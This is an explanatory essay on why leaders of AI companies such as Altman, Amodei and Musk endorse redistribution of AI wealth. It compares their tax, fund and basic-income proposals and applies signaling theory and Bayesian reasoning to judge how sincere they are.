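# Why frontier AI leaders endorse redistribution, and how to judge their sincerity

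## What AI company leaders have proposed

Several leaders of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies have asked governments to share out the wealth that AI produces. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies pay a yearly tax in their own shares. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that the government take a cut of his company's sales. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer xAI, predicts a "universal high income". Their companies stand to gain more from AI than almost anyone else, which raises the question of why they would ask for redistribution, meaning a transfer of income or wealth from those who gain most to others, and whether to believe them.

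How to judge these leaders' sincerity depends largely on exactly what they proposed. A call to tax every large company in America is more specific than a hope that everyone will be rich, but a leader who endorses either has not yet given anything away by doing so.

### The terms

The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity for which Knight (2026) wrote *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no duty to work. People usually call this universal basic income (UBI). Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs do not count, however generous.

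A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for the public and may pay out the returns. Alaska has run one since the 1970s, funded by oil revenue, and it pays residents a yearly dividend. An equity stake is part-ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the value of the company.

According to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in October 2026. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before it, outsiders can only guess what the shares are worth, and owners struggle to sell them. Afterwards, anyone can look up the market price of a promised share.

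OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. This status does not give the public shares or a claim on the profits.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

The oldest and most detailed plan that any of these leaders has published is in Altman (2021), *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay dated March 16, 2021. The title extends Moore's Law, a rule of thumb about computer chips, which for decades doubled in power at the same price about every two years. Altman said at an event on taxation that the cost of intelligence would halve on a similar schedule, according to the transcript in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*.

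Altman expected power to shift from labor to capital. If software does more of the work, wages make up less of the economy's income, and a tax system that relies on wages works worse every year. He therefore wanted to tax companies and land, the two assets he expected to hold most of the value. Companies above a certain valuation (he left the threshold open) would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of privately held land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares and could spend the money on anything. Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. He thought citizens who owned shares would want the companies to do well.

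Altman estimated that after ten years the payment would be about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. He started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would roughly double in ten years, and subtracted 15% for the fall in prices that the tax itself would cause. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 per adult. About $5,100 of this would come from landowners and the rest from every large company in the country, whether or not it has anything to do with AI.

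Altman suggested starting with small distributions and applying the full 2.5% rate only once the economy had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. He noted that the last 50% rise took 13 years, or a little over 3% a year. At that pace, the full rate would start more than ten years after the law passed. Reaching both the 50% growth and the $13,500 within ten years would require the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. Altman expected AI to bring much faster growth than that, so his plan is consistent, but it works only if the boom he predicted happens.

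Altman also considered control, mostly in the form of limits on voters. A constitutional amendment would fix the allowable range of the tax so that people could not keep voting themselves more money, and the law would stop anyone from borrowing against future payments. He named no trustees for the fund. Private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let their tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public. In 2021 OpenAI was private and far below that revenue, so it would have owed nothing under the plan at the time, but it has since passed the threshold. Altman called the idea a conversation starter.

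Altman began a study of unconditional cash payments in 2016. Knight reports that in a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, Altman said he no longer thought fixed payments alone could handle the economic shifts that AI would bring. He now favored public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", an idea he had described on the *All-In* podcast in 2024. Each person would get a share of the processing capacity that AI models run on, to use, resell or donate.

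AI companies sell what compute produces, so a government that bought a share of compute for every citizen would send much of the money back to OpenAI and its rivals. The idea is also hard to reconcile with another of Altman's aims. At an investors' conference in March 2026, he spoke of making intelligence "too cheap to meter" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). If that happens, everyone gains as a user, but a person's share of compute may not be worth much to anyone else. A stake in the companies does not have this problem, which may be why he has recently discussed the two ideas together.

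OpenAI addressed ownership in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper released on April 6, 2026. It described its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". The best-known is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea on the grounds that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", so more people should own a share of them.

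According to The Decoder, the paper does not say who would finance the fund, leaving that for policymakers and AI companies to work out. To Vima described a fund that AI companies would partly finance. Neither account gives a percentage. OpenAI was somewhat more specific about taxes. To keep programs such as Social Security solvent, it wanted higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate taxes on sustained returns from AI, and taxes related to automated labor. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) also reports proposals for fast-response safety-net programs and faster construction of the electrical grid, which OpenAI needs for its data centers. OpenAI itself offered a pilot program of research grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for its own software. Altman told Axios, as relayed by To Vima, that some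 of the ideas "will be good" and some "will be bad".

Two months later, Altman asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed that the public take half of the big AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, cite people with knowledge of the conversation who said Altman wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. OpenAI was thinking of donated shares, which industry sources quoted by Fortune (2026) guessed would amount to 1% to 5%. Under Altman's 2021 plan, a company would have handed over about 5% of its equity every two years.

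### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei has given only one specific figure for redistribution, in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. One remedy he suggested was a "token tax". (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.) Whenever someone used a model and the company made money, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution "in some way". He added, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest."

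The interviewers wrote that such a tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay from January 2026, Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on them taking in about $3 trillion a year. Three percent of that is $90 billion, or $360 a year for each of Altman's 250 million adults. At $90 billion a year, raising the first trillion would take about eleven years, and a tax on model revenue alone would take longer. The money could help fund retraining or unemployment benefits, but $360 a year is not enough to live on.

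Anthropic as a company was more guarded. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) surveyed nine groups of policies from outside economists and others, with a disclaimer that the proposals did not necessarily represent the company's own positions. It said that taxes on tokens and compute "deserve serious study", though they would reduce Anthropic's revenue and profit. It also cited the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who suggest that a token tax may work while humans are still the main consumers, but that a tax on hardware might work better if AI systems themselves come to use up much of the economy's resources.

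In the January essay, Amodei made a stronger case in principle but no longer gave a figure. He argued that a macroeconomic problem of this size would need government action, and that the natural response was progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He compared today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which came to about 2% of US economic output, and noted that Musk's roughly $700 billion already exceeded the modern equivalent. He argued that inequality on the scale he expected morally justified a more robust tax policy. For billionaires who might not be persuaded by the moral argument, he added that if they refused to back a good version of the tax, they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". He also mentioned that he and his co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, a private promise separate from any tax.

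By June 2026, Amodei and Anthropic had set out a full program in two parts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced demand for labor on a large scale, a significant fraction of the workforce would likely need long-term income support. He suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) gives the details and sorts policies by the unemployment rate.

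With unemployment around 5%, which is roughly normal, Anthropic would expand the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children at birth, first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to all working-age adults. Holders could draw on the money for retraining or relocation. Anthropic wants the accounts to be able to hold equity in AI companies, but it does not specify who would supply the shares. A company would give something up by donating shares, but would gain a buyer for its stock if the accounts purchased them. The same tier includes wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow slowly and would not cushion job losses in the near term.

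If unemployment reached around 10%, the government would extend unemployment insurance and pay for basic needs once the insurance ran out. Anthropic would also support rules that limit how fast firms displace workers, as long as the rules apply equally to every firm. Such rules could cost an AI company more than a 3% tax would, since they would restrict how customers use its product.

Basic income, AI wealth funds and levies on AI use appear only in the last tier, where unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, though it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". That threshold is high, since US unemployment reached about 25% in the Great Depression and nearly 15% in April 2020. If Anthropic means the Depression peak, even the worst case in Amodei's forecast, 20%, would not trigger the policies he is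 best known for in the press.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship program for early-career people. It wrote that it was willing to help fund the responses it recommends. That summer, a group of House members introduced a bill to tax AI tokens or AI revenue, at rates starting at 2% and 3%, close to what Amodei had floated. But when Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they supported the proposed taxes, neither responded.

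### Elon Musk and others

Musk's "universal high income" is the largest promise and the hardest to assess. In the remarks that Knight quotes, Musk expects AI and robotics to make work optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. He also says there will be no poverty, "and so no need to save money". These predictions don't specify a tax, a fund or a payer, so they don't show what Musk would want Congress to do. Congress may not need to do anything if goods become nearly free, but otherwise somebody has to pay for the high income, and Musk's companies would be an obvious source of the money.

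Two other heads of large AI developers have said less, and their remarks did not include a mechanism for redistribution. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Harvard graduates in 2017 that society should explore ideas like universal basic income. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in 2025 that AI could bring great abundance and that distributing it fairly was more of a political question.

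Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that presidential candidates should run on abolishing income tax for people who earn less than $100,000. That group supplied only about 15% of income tax revenue last year, so the government could probably afford it. But a tax cut on wages would not help people who no longer earn them. Osmonbekov notes that, outside the AI developers, Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on the tokens it uses.

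Many people in the industry oppose these proposals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that a basic income "would turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". In 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the idea of a workless society living on government benefits as a fantasy of the left. After Amodei repeated his warning about jobs at a Washington summit that September, Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) described "a stark divide" over what to do. Leaders who endorse redistribution are therefore choosing a position that some of their peers disapprove of.

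### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Who controls the money | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Large companies, 2.5% of value a year in shares; landowners, 2.5% in dollars | Every citizen over 18 | A new law; full rate after 50% economic growth | A national fund with no named trustees; citizens spend freely | Small payments soon after the law passes |
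| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024 and 2026) | Not stated | Everyone | Not stated | Each holder | Not stated |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | Left to policymakers and AI companies | Every citizen | Returns on the fund's assets | A national fund | No date |
| Token tax (Amodei, May 2025) | AI companies, perhaps 3% of model revenue | Not stated | Each paid use of a model | The government | No date |
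| Progressive tax (Amodei, January 2026) | The wealthy in general, or AI companies | Not stated | Extreme inequality | The government | No date |
| Capital accounts (Anthropic, June 2026) | The government; source of AI shares left open | Eventually all working-age adults | None | Account holders, within withdrawal rules | Now |
| Basic income (Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026) | "Relevant companies" or people with capital gains | Everyone, if it is universal | Large and permanent job loss | The government | Only after the trigger |
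| Universal high income (Musk) | Not stated | Everyone | AI and robots make work optional | Not stated | In 10 to 20 years |
| Income tax exemption (Khosla, March 2026) | The Treasury, through lost revenue | Earners below $100,000 | None | Earners keep their own pay | After a presidential election |

The column for who pays is the weakest. Of the proposals from the heads of AI companies, only Altman's 2021 equity fund and Amodei's 2025 token tax specify both a payer and a rate. As OpenAI and Anthropic grew richer, they replaced rates with lists of options for discussion. There are innocent explanations for this. An essayist can propose a number more easily than a company with investors and lawyers can, and Anthropic's framework is far more careful than the token tax about which policy suits which situation. The share offers that Anthropic and Musk made in October 2026, which Diamandis describes,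 do include numbers, but they are voluntary gifts rather than taxes. The early proposals are still more useful for holding these leaders to their word.

These endorsements can be read in three ways. They may be empty talk that requires no sacrifice and commits the speakers to nothing. They may be a bid for public acceptance, meant to make the companies' power and profits look legitimate and to head off harsher taxes or a forced transfer of shares. Or the leaders may be sincere, expecting AI to seriously damage wages and wanting those who gain from it, including themselves, to pay for the damage.

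## What a statement can reveal about intent

A leader could give the same speech in favor of redistribution under any of the three readings. Outsiders cannot see what the leader wants, only what the leader said, what the leader gave up by saying it, and what would happen if the leader went back on it. Economists have studied this problem in job applicants, and political scientists have studied it in governments that threaten war. Much of what they found applies to company leaders too.

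### Sincerity, credibility and usefulness

A leader is sincere if they want and intend what they say. A promise is credible if the audience has good reason to expect the leader to keep it, whatever the motive.

Anyone who hopes to receive money from an AI company should prefer an insincere executive's enforceable contract to a sincere executive's unenforceable promise. Suppose a chief executive who cares only about profit signs an enforceable contract to pay 3% of revenue into a public fund because investors insisted on it. The public can count on that money. Suppose another chief executive badly wants to share the wealth and says so in every interview, but signs nothing. If the board replaces this person next year, the public has no claim on the company.

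Sincerity still matters, because no contract covers every circumstance. Anthropic, for example, has said it is willing to pay its fair share in a severe jobs crisis but has not settled on the policies. Whoever sets those policies will decide what the offer is worth, so it helps to know what they want.

A promise can also be credible but of little use, such as a binding commitment to give every citizen one dollar. A proposal can be useful whatever its author intended. If Congress passed a token tax, it would raise the same amount whether or not Amodei was sincere when he suggested it.

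### When free statements inform

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. It can still tell the listener something. Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, asks why anyone would listen to a person who is obviously trying to change their mind. One answer is that the two may want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that the listener's reaction can do harm even when speaking itself does none. A listener who acts on a lie may do something that hurts the liar as well.

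In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire an applicant, Sally, for either a demanding job, which suits people of high ability, or an undemanding one, which suits people of low ability. Rayco doesn't know Sally's ability. If it is high, she gains 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other. If it is low, she gains 1 from the undemanding job and nothing from the demanding one, which would only stress her. In this case Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would get her the wrong job.

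Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor the work, so Sally would gain 2 from it even if her ability were low. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. "I want AI companies to share their wealth" fails this test when the listener is a voter deciding how favorably to view the company, because a leader who doesn't intend to share would also want the voter to believe it.

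That isn't a reason to ignore everything these leaders say. Farrell and Rabin think sensible listeners start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

Most real cases fall between shared and opposed interests. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while talk between direct opponents conveys no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the cases in between, with an informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and under some further assumptions, reports are more informative when the two people's preferences are more similar.

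Suppose an AI leader knows how heavy a tax on AI companies the country will need, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the government doesn't. The government considers every level equally likely and will set whatever tax it thinks the country needs. The leader accepts that a tax is necessary but would like it to be 10 points lower than the country needs. If the government believed any exact figure the leader gave, the leader would always understate the need by 10 points, so the government can't believe exact figures.

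The government can, however, believe a leader's choice between two vague statements: "heavy", meaning a tax above 70, and "moderate", meaning one below 70. It responds by setting the tax at the middle of the stated range, 85 or 35. A leader who wants a tax 10 points too low then has reason to answer honestly. If the leader knows that the right level is 80, they would like 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so they say "heavy". If they know it is 65, they would like 55, which is closer to 35, so they say "moderate". If the leader wanted a tax only 5 points too low, the government could distinguish up to three ranges. At 25 points or more, it could learn nothing from what the leader says.

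This also explains why people give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, such as Amodei's remark that a token tax would not benefit him economically. If the government acts on such statements, a leader who calls for a heavy tax will get one, so it would be odd to call for it insincerely. But a leader who expects Congress to do nothing can call for a heavy tax, enjoy the approval and pay nothing, so the call is as uninformative as Sally's claim about the better-paid job.

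Promises have a further problem because they concern what the speaker will do later. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. If Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to and he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. A promise to work hard on a joint project may not be self-committing. In one such project, they earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack off, but one who slacks while the other works hard earns 8. Susan would like Roberto to believe that she will work hard, but once he does, she earns more by slacking.

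If an AI leader endorses redistribution and the public believes it, people may become friendlier to the company, but this usually gives the leader no more reason to hand over money than before.

### Why a gesture must cost the insincere more

When people can't rely on what others say, they can look at what others are willing to spend money or effort on. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* how employers could learn something about applicants from their education, even if it didn't make them more productive. The critical assumption is that getting an education takes less effort or money for able people.

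In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If they require 1.5, a less productive worker who gets the education earns 2 and spends 1.5, which leaves 0.5, so he does better by skipping school and earning 1. A more productive worker spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so school is worth it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Below 1 everyone would meet it, and above 2 nobody would. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it however expensive it was.

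The same reasoning applies to a leader's gestures. Take a committed leader, who wants redistribution and would carry it out, and an uncommitted leader, who would not. Suppose anyone who makes a certain gesture earns goodwill worth 10 from the public (all numbers here are illustrative). Each leader makes the gesture only if the goodwill outweighs what they give up by making it.

| Gesture | Reward | Committed leader's cost and net gain | Uncommitted leader's cost and net gain | Who makes it |
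|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free speech | 10 | 0, gains 10 | 0, gains 10 | Both |
| A costly act | 10 | 8, gains 2 | 15, loses 5 | Only the committed leader |
| The same act, with a larger reward | 20 | 8, gains 12 | 15, gains 5 | Both |
| An act twice as costly | 20 | 16, gains 4 | 30, loses 10 | Only the committed leader |

The same costly act is a good test when the reward is 10 and a useless one when the reward is 20, so a larger reward calls for a costlier test. Goodwill is probably worth much more to AI companies now than it was in 2021, and a gesture that would have been convincing then may not be convincing today. The companies' revenue is far larger, Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and a senator has proposed taking half of the biggest companies.

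It is less obvious why the same act should cost one leader 8 and another 15. A billion-dollar gift takes a billion dollars from anyone who makes it, and it costs a committed leader less only in the sense that they value what the money does for other people. But a gift that would ruin one founder is trivial for another, so a large donation may reflect a donor's wealth more than their intentions. Spence also noted that education can bring other returns, such as status, which count as part of the reward. For a gift of shares, these could include tax deductions, good press and easier hiring.

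### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways governments try to make their threats and commitments believable. They can sink costs, by paying up front for something like mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a commitment so public that voters will punish them for abandoning it.

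A company leader sinks costs by giving money away for good. The gift is evidence of what the leader wants, but it doesn't change what the leader will do next, because keeping the rest of the promise is as expensive as it was before. Tying hands changes that later choice by adding a penalty for breaking the promise. If keeping the promise costs 10 and breaking it brings a penalty of 15, even a leader with no interest in redistribution will keep it. If the penalty is only 5, the same leader will break it.

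Sinking costs is mainly evidence of sincerity, but tying hands can make a statement credible even when the speaker is insincere. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between signaling and commitment, which international relations scholars had often confused. A company can tie its hands with a windfall clause, a binding advance promise to give away a set share of extraordinarily large profits.

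In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case, and he left this as a puzzle. Companies that tie their hands also take a risk, since a binding promise made in a boom still applies in a slump.

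Public statements can constrain leaders a little, because going back on them is embarrassing, but only if people can tell when a leader has done so. A leader who names a tax rate and then opposes a bill at that rate has plainly reversed course, while one who predicts a universal high income can oppose almost any bill without contradiction.

The case for sinking costs is weaker when the stakes are very high. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from calming its rivals' fears, because it would then have a chance to dominate them. It would therefore accept any up-front cost that a restrained government would accept.

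The table above assumed that goodwill is worth the same to both leaders. Suppose instead that it is worth 10 to the committed leader and 20 to the uncommitted one, who hopes to protect a fortune that an angry public would tax. Then both will make a gesture that costs the committed leader 8 and the uncommitted one 15. This objection applies to a company only if the uncommitted leader expects a lot from the public's goodwill. That is plausible if the leader would otherwise lose half the company, but much less so if Congress is unlikely to act anyway.

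### Installment and reducible costs

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sinking costs and tying hands differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct affects it. Combining these two properties gives four possibilities, so Quek added the missing two. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but loses less if it later goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

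In 2023 Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote about safety and military uses rather than redistribution, but the scheme carries over. The last column of this table gives possible equivalents for a company that promises to share its wealth.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct matter? | CSET's example for AI | Equivalent for sharing wealth |
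|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities | A gift that the donor cannot take back |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the promise | Public commitments to test AI models | A contract with a penalty for default |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems | Yearly payments that the company cannot cancel |
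| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover them by keeping the promise | Investments in AI models that people can interpret more easily | Shares that an outside party holds until the company has paid what it promised |

The arrangement in the bottom right corner is a form of escrow. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options for governments, because they give a material reason to keep a promise and don't rely on anyone's outrage. The deposit still has to exceed what the sender would gain by breaking the promise.

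CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if they back down. That definition fits tying hands and reducible costs better than sunk costs and installment costs, which are the same whether or not the sender backs down. A company that sends a signal of either of the last two kinds could truthfully call it costly and still lose nothing by breaking its promise.

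One of CSET's three case studies concerns companies that release large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count Anthropic's decision to hold back an early model as an installment cost, because the company gave up possible revenue that it could not recover. They consider OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks a less successful signal of caution, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic's forgone revenue was a real cost, but a company that wasn't ready to compete might also have waited. The comparison is more useful as a warning against judging a company by one act when another suggests the opposite.

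Quek also tested how ordinary people react to the four kinds of cost, in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

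| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types of cost, threats with a small cost scored slightly lower than free threats, but the differences could be chance. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. The other three types helped when the cost was high, although for installment costs that improvement could also be chance. Comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows, because the free threats scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 even though X paid nothing in any of them. The wording alone probably affected the answers.

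The experiment measured what people believed about an imaginary war, so it can't show whether they were right. But in the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants who read the version with no sunk cost found the threat credible. If people react similarly to promises from AI leaders, an endorsement with no sunk cost could persuade much of the public, whether or not people should believe it.

### How much to change one's mind

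Real signals don't sort people perfectly. Some committed leaders stay silent, and some uncommitted ones make expensive gestures. What matters is how much more often the committed make them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, turns this into a number:

P(committed, given the act) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the probability, before we see the act, that the leader is committed, *a* is the share of committed leaders who would perform the act, and *b* is the share of uncommitted leaders who would.

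In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 leaders are committed, so *p* is 0.30. If 95% of committed leaders and 80% of uncommitted ones would give a speech in favor of redistribution, then 285 committed and 560 uncommitted leaders give it. Committed leaders make up 285 of the 845 speakers, so the speech raises the probability that a leader is committed only slightly, from 0.30 to about 0.34.

Now suppose that 40% of committed leaders, but only 5% of uncommitted ones, would back a tax on themselves. That comes to 120 committed leaders and 35 uncommitted ones, so the probability that a leader who backs the tax is committed rises to about 0.77.

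We can use the same numbers to judge a leader who doesn't do these things. Only 15 committed leaders decline to give the speech, against 140 uncommitted ones, so silence lowers the probability that a leader is committed from 0.30 to about 0.10. When nearly everyone in an industry endorses redistribution, a refusal is much more informative than another endorsement. Failing to back the tax lowers the probability only to about 0.21, because most committed leaders don't back it either. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every leader who hasn't made a large sacrifice as a fraud.

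The result for the tax depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of uncommitted leaders would endorse it. If uncommitted leaders realize that the tax will never pass, more of them will endorse it. If 20% do, the probability that a leader who endorses the tax is committed falls from about 0.77 to 0.46. Two people can therefore agree on everything a leader has done and still disagree about the leader's sincerity, because they have different views of what an insincere leader would have done in the same position.

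Repeating a speech also adds very little evidence, because a leader willing to give it once is usually willing to give it ten times. Treating ten speeches by one leader as independent evidence would overstate their weight, raising the probability from 0.30 to about 0.70.

### Limits of the model

Both worked examples divide leaders into the committed and the uncommitted, but few real people fit either group. A leader may want both public approval and redistribution, so evidence of one motive is not evidence against the other. Commitment also varies in degree. Altman reportedly wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but would not support giving it half. A sacrifice shows that a leader will go at least that far, but one who would accept a 3% tax may still fight a 30% one. An observer also has to guess what the leader gave up and expected in return, which are both harder to see in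 practice than in a table.

People also change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, which includes changes in what individual decision-makers want and in who the decision-makers are. They worry especially about people who acquire much more power than they have ever had, since past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do with it. A founder who sincerely supports redistribution today may feel differently with a hundred times the money.

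Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem, which affects even people whose wishes stay the same. If AI makes the economy grow enormously, a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial by the time a company has to decide whether to keep its promise. Public disapproval might also matter less if the company no longer needs much from the public. Patell and Guest write about governments, and the problem is less serious for companies, which remain subject to courts and tax collectors in a way that a dominant superpower would not. But it is still a reason to set penalties as a share of future wealth rather than as a fixed sum.

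Finally, a chief executive can endorse a tax while the board, the investors and the lobbyists oppose it, without anyone lying. If the chief executive leaves, the company must still honor the contracts they signed, but their successor can ignore what they said in interviews. The costs may also fall on different people. A founder who gives away personal shares makes a real sacrifice but does not commit the company to any policy, while a chief executive who commits company money is mostly spending other people's. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* also cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

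## The view that the endorsements are cheap talk

Critics doubted technology executives' support for basic income well before the current AI boom. In *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, Rushkoff (2018), who writes about the digital economy, recalled a talk he gave at Uber's headquarters in 2016. He attacked the company for wrecking the taxi market, and an employee asked him, "What about UBI?" Rushkoff had been an ardent supporter of the idea until then, but he concluded that it would let Uber carry on as before. The government would top up the drivers' low earnings, and people would spend the money with the same few companies, whose owners would end up with it. He called UBI "hush money" and wrote that a company that really wanted to share could give 10% of its shares to the people who worked for it, or to the towns whose roads it used.

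Rushkoff's main complaint was that basic income would serve the companies even if it came about. Critics in 2026 more often doubt that the companies would pay for it. In Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires' UBI support* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said she was skeptical that Musk and Altman would accept the necessary taxes, which would have to target AI. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman said of their motives, "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business." In a *Washington Post* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, Scott Santens, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for basic income, called Musk's version "a marketing tactic" to stop people getting angry about losing their jobs. Watson Coleman has introduced a bill for a basic income pilot, so she and Santens both had a reason to welcome a famous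 ally, which makes their doubts more telling than those of someone who opposes the policy.

The sceptics' case, put together from several critics, goes roughly like this:

1. Endorsing redistribution costs a leader nothing.
2. The leader would owe something only after AI had destroyed a lot of jobs, and people may dispute whether that has happened.
3. The payer is usually the government, or "companies" in general.
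4. The leader names no amount and no date.
5. The leader keeps changing the proposal, so nobody can hold them to any one version.

If all of this is true, we can learn almost nothing from an endorsement about what a leader would give up. Nearly all of it is true of Musk, but it is much less true of Altman and Amodei.

### Who would pay, and how much

On April 17, 2026, Musk posted that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours (Washington Times, 2026). Musk added that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods much faster than the money supply grew. This suggests that he expects the government to pay for the checks with newly created money, in which case nobody, including Musk, would get a tax bill. Widerquist, in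 *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, called the prediction about inflation possible but naïve, and noted that Musk had made much the same brief comment before.

The economist Jesse Rothstein told the *Post* that the only way to fund a basic income was to "massively tax" the people who own the machines. A 2019 study he co-wrote found that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would require nearly doubling federal tax revenue. Payments to 250 million adults, the number Altman used in 2021, would total $3 trillion a year.

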